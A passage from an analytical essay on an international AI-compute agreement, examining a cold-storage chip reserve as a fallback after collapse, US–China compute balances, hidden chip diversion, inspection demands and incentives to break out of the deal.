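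Forethought's option is also better suited to a deal that may fail more than once, because governments could return to a cap on chips after each collapse without rebuilding anything. To return to Plan A, they would have to find host countries again, build new data centres and persuade investors to fund the kind of asset that soldiers had recently destroyed.

### Who gains from the old balance

Cold storage would preserve a distribution of power that the deal itself had changed. Forethought compares the plan's figures for 2040 with the fallback.

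| Share of computing power | In use in 2040 | In cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| All other countries | 45% | 12% |

The United States has less than twice as much computing power as China while the deal lasts, but ten times as much after the destruction. Other countries' relative position worsens the most, although they would have little say in the decision to destroy chips.

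The paper's fivefold rule gives a rough idea of what this means. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would take the United States a year with the chips it had before the deal, that cold storage holds the same amount, and that each country puts all its chips into one project.

| Illustration for 2040 | United States needs | China needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody destroys any chips | 1 day | 1.5 days |
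| Only cold storage survives | 1 year | 5 years |
| Only cold storage survives, algorithms ten times better | 10 weeks | 1 year |

Destruction slows both countries greatly, but it turns an American lead of half a day into one of four years. If China broke the deal, the United States could destroy the Chinese data centres and end up much further ahead, whereas China could punish an American violation only by falling far behind. The American threat to destroy chips is therefore more believable than the Chinese one, and the arrangement deters China better than it deters the United States. The two countries' stored stocks in 2025 would have had the same weakness.

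In absolute terms, China might still prefer that the chips be destroyed, because a race to rebuild them would take years and leave time to negotiate, whereas a race to restart stored chips would take only a day. Its preference depends on whether its leaders fear an uncontrolled AI more than an American one.

The old balance would not fully return. China would keep the algorithms everyone had published, and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought worries that China's industrial strength could let it win a race that followed a breakdown, especially if neither side destroyed its chips.

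### Would the weaker side accept it?

A government deciding whether to sign would compare the fallback with what it expected to have without a deal. In 2029 China might lose little by accepting an 8 percent share, because that is about what it already has. By 2035 it might believe its own chip industry would have raised its share to 20 or 30 percent without a deal, so the fallback would seem worse than not having signed.

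thezvi reports one critic's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject any deal that fixed American superiority in place. If so, thezvi thinks there may be no terms that both sides could accept, since Washington would want a great deal in return for equality. But thezvi adds that other agreements have looked just as impossible until governments wanted them badly enough. Friedman sees the same conflict from both sides. Access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing, and these are the concessions that Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

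To satisfy both governments, Plan A gives China a larger share while the deal lasts and the United States a larger share if it fails. This could make a first agreement possible. A second would be harder to reach, because the collapse would have shown China that its gains could disappear and the United States that China kept the algorithms. China would then probably ask for a bigger reserve, and the United States would probably ask for less openness.

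The members could adjust the reserve over time. China's part might grow slightly each year it kept the deal, so that leaving later would not mean going back to the situation in 2029. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests adding things that both sides would want to survive, such as models built to be safe at the expense of efficiency, and chips that can run only those models.

### What would be left for a second agreement

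Cold storage sets the starting point of a new race only if little else survives. Chip factories are the largest problem. If the reserve equals the world's stock in 2030, the factories of 2033 would match it with new chips every four or five days, at the average pace of the previous year. The factories of 2040 would match it in less than two and a half hours. Even if only one in a thousand of those 2040 factories survived, they would replace the reserve in about three months.

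Hidden chips are nearly as serious a problem. One of the plan's authors estimates that a well-run Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, and thinks an American one could do about the same. At the start of the deal, that would be about 1 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, compared with 16 million in China's part of the reserve. If only China cheated, and it kept diverting the same share as the total grew, it would have about 100 million hidden H100-equivalents by 2033, six times its cold storage. A collapse then would leave the United States with 160 million and China with 116 million. By 2040, the hidden chips would outnumber the American reserve by about 60 to one.

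To keep the hidden stock at 1 million after the world's computing power grows a hundredfold, inspectors would have to account for 99.995 percent of that computing power instead of 99.5 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges this growing burden. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule.

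A fixed reserve also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times better, the members would have to cut cold storage to a tenth of its size to keep the race as slow as before. They would probably struggle to agree on this, because each side would be giving up part of the only stock its rival couldn't touch.

If the members solved these problems, a second agreement would start from a better position than after an ordinary collapse. Each government would know roughly what the other had, and neither would have made much progress in a few months of racing. The reserve would already be in use, so the governments would need to decide whether to put all of it back or agree on a new balance.

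### Whether a fallback makes leaving more tempting

If a collapse would be less harmful, governments have less reason to avoid causing one. In the earlier calculation, a government that trusted its rival gained by breaking out only if its chance of a decisive lead was above 50 percent. That calculation assigned a value of 20 to a race that nobody wins and 60 to a continued halt. If cold storage made the race slower and safer, so that the government valued it at 40, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. If the fallback left the United States with ten times China's computing power, and the United States valued that outcome at 50, its threshold would be 20 percent.

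The same slowness makes a decisive lead harder to win. A government that could finish an intelligence explosion in 14 hours might expect to win before anyone reacted, but not if its rival destroyed most of its chips in the first hour and left it with a year's work to do. If the fallback lowers the threshold from 50 to 33 percent but cuts the chance of success from 60 to 20 percent, the government stays in the deal. Cold storage therefore discourages a breakout when the destruction is fast and certain. If a government thinks its rival will hesitate, it can hope to keep its new chips and fall back on the reserve if it is wrong.

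The temptation would probably be greatest just before China caught up. An American president who regretted the deal could cut off the continue messages, accept heavy economic losses and return to a tenfold advantage without training anything forbidden. China would not have this option, because any use of its own cold storage would leave it further behind.

A larger reserve increases this temptation, but a smaller one makes hidden chips more decisive. The members could agree that whoever left first would forfeit part of its reserve, but they would have no way to enforce this, because cold storage is designed to keep the chips out of a rival's reach.
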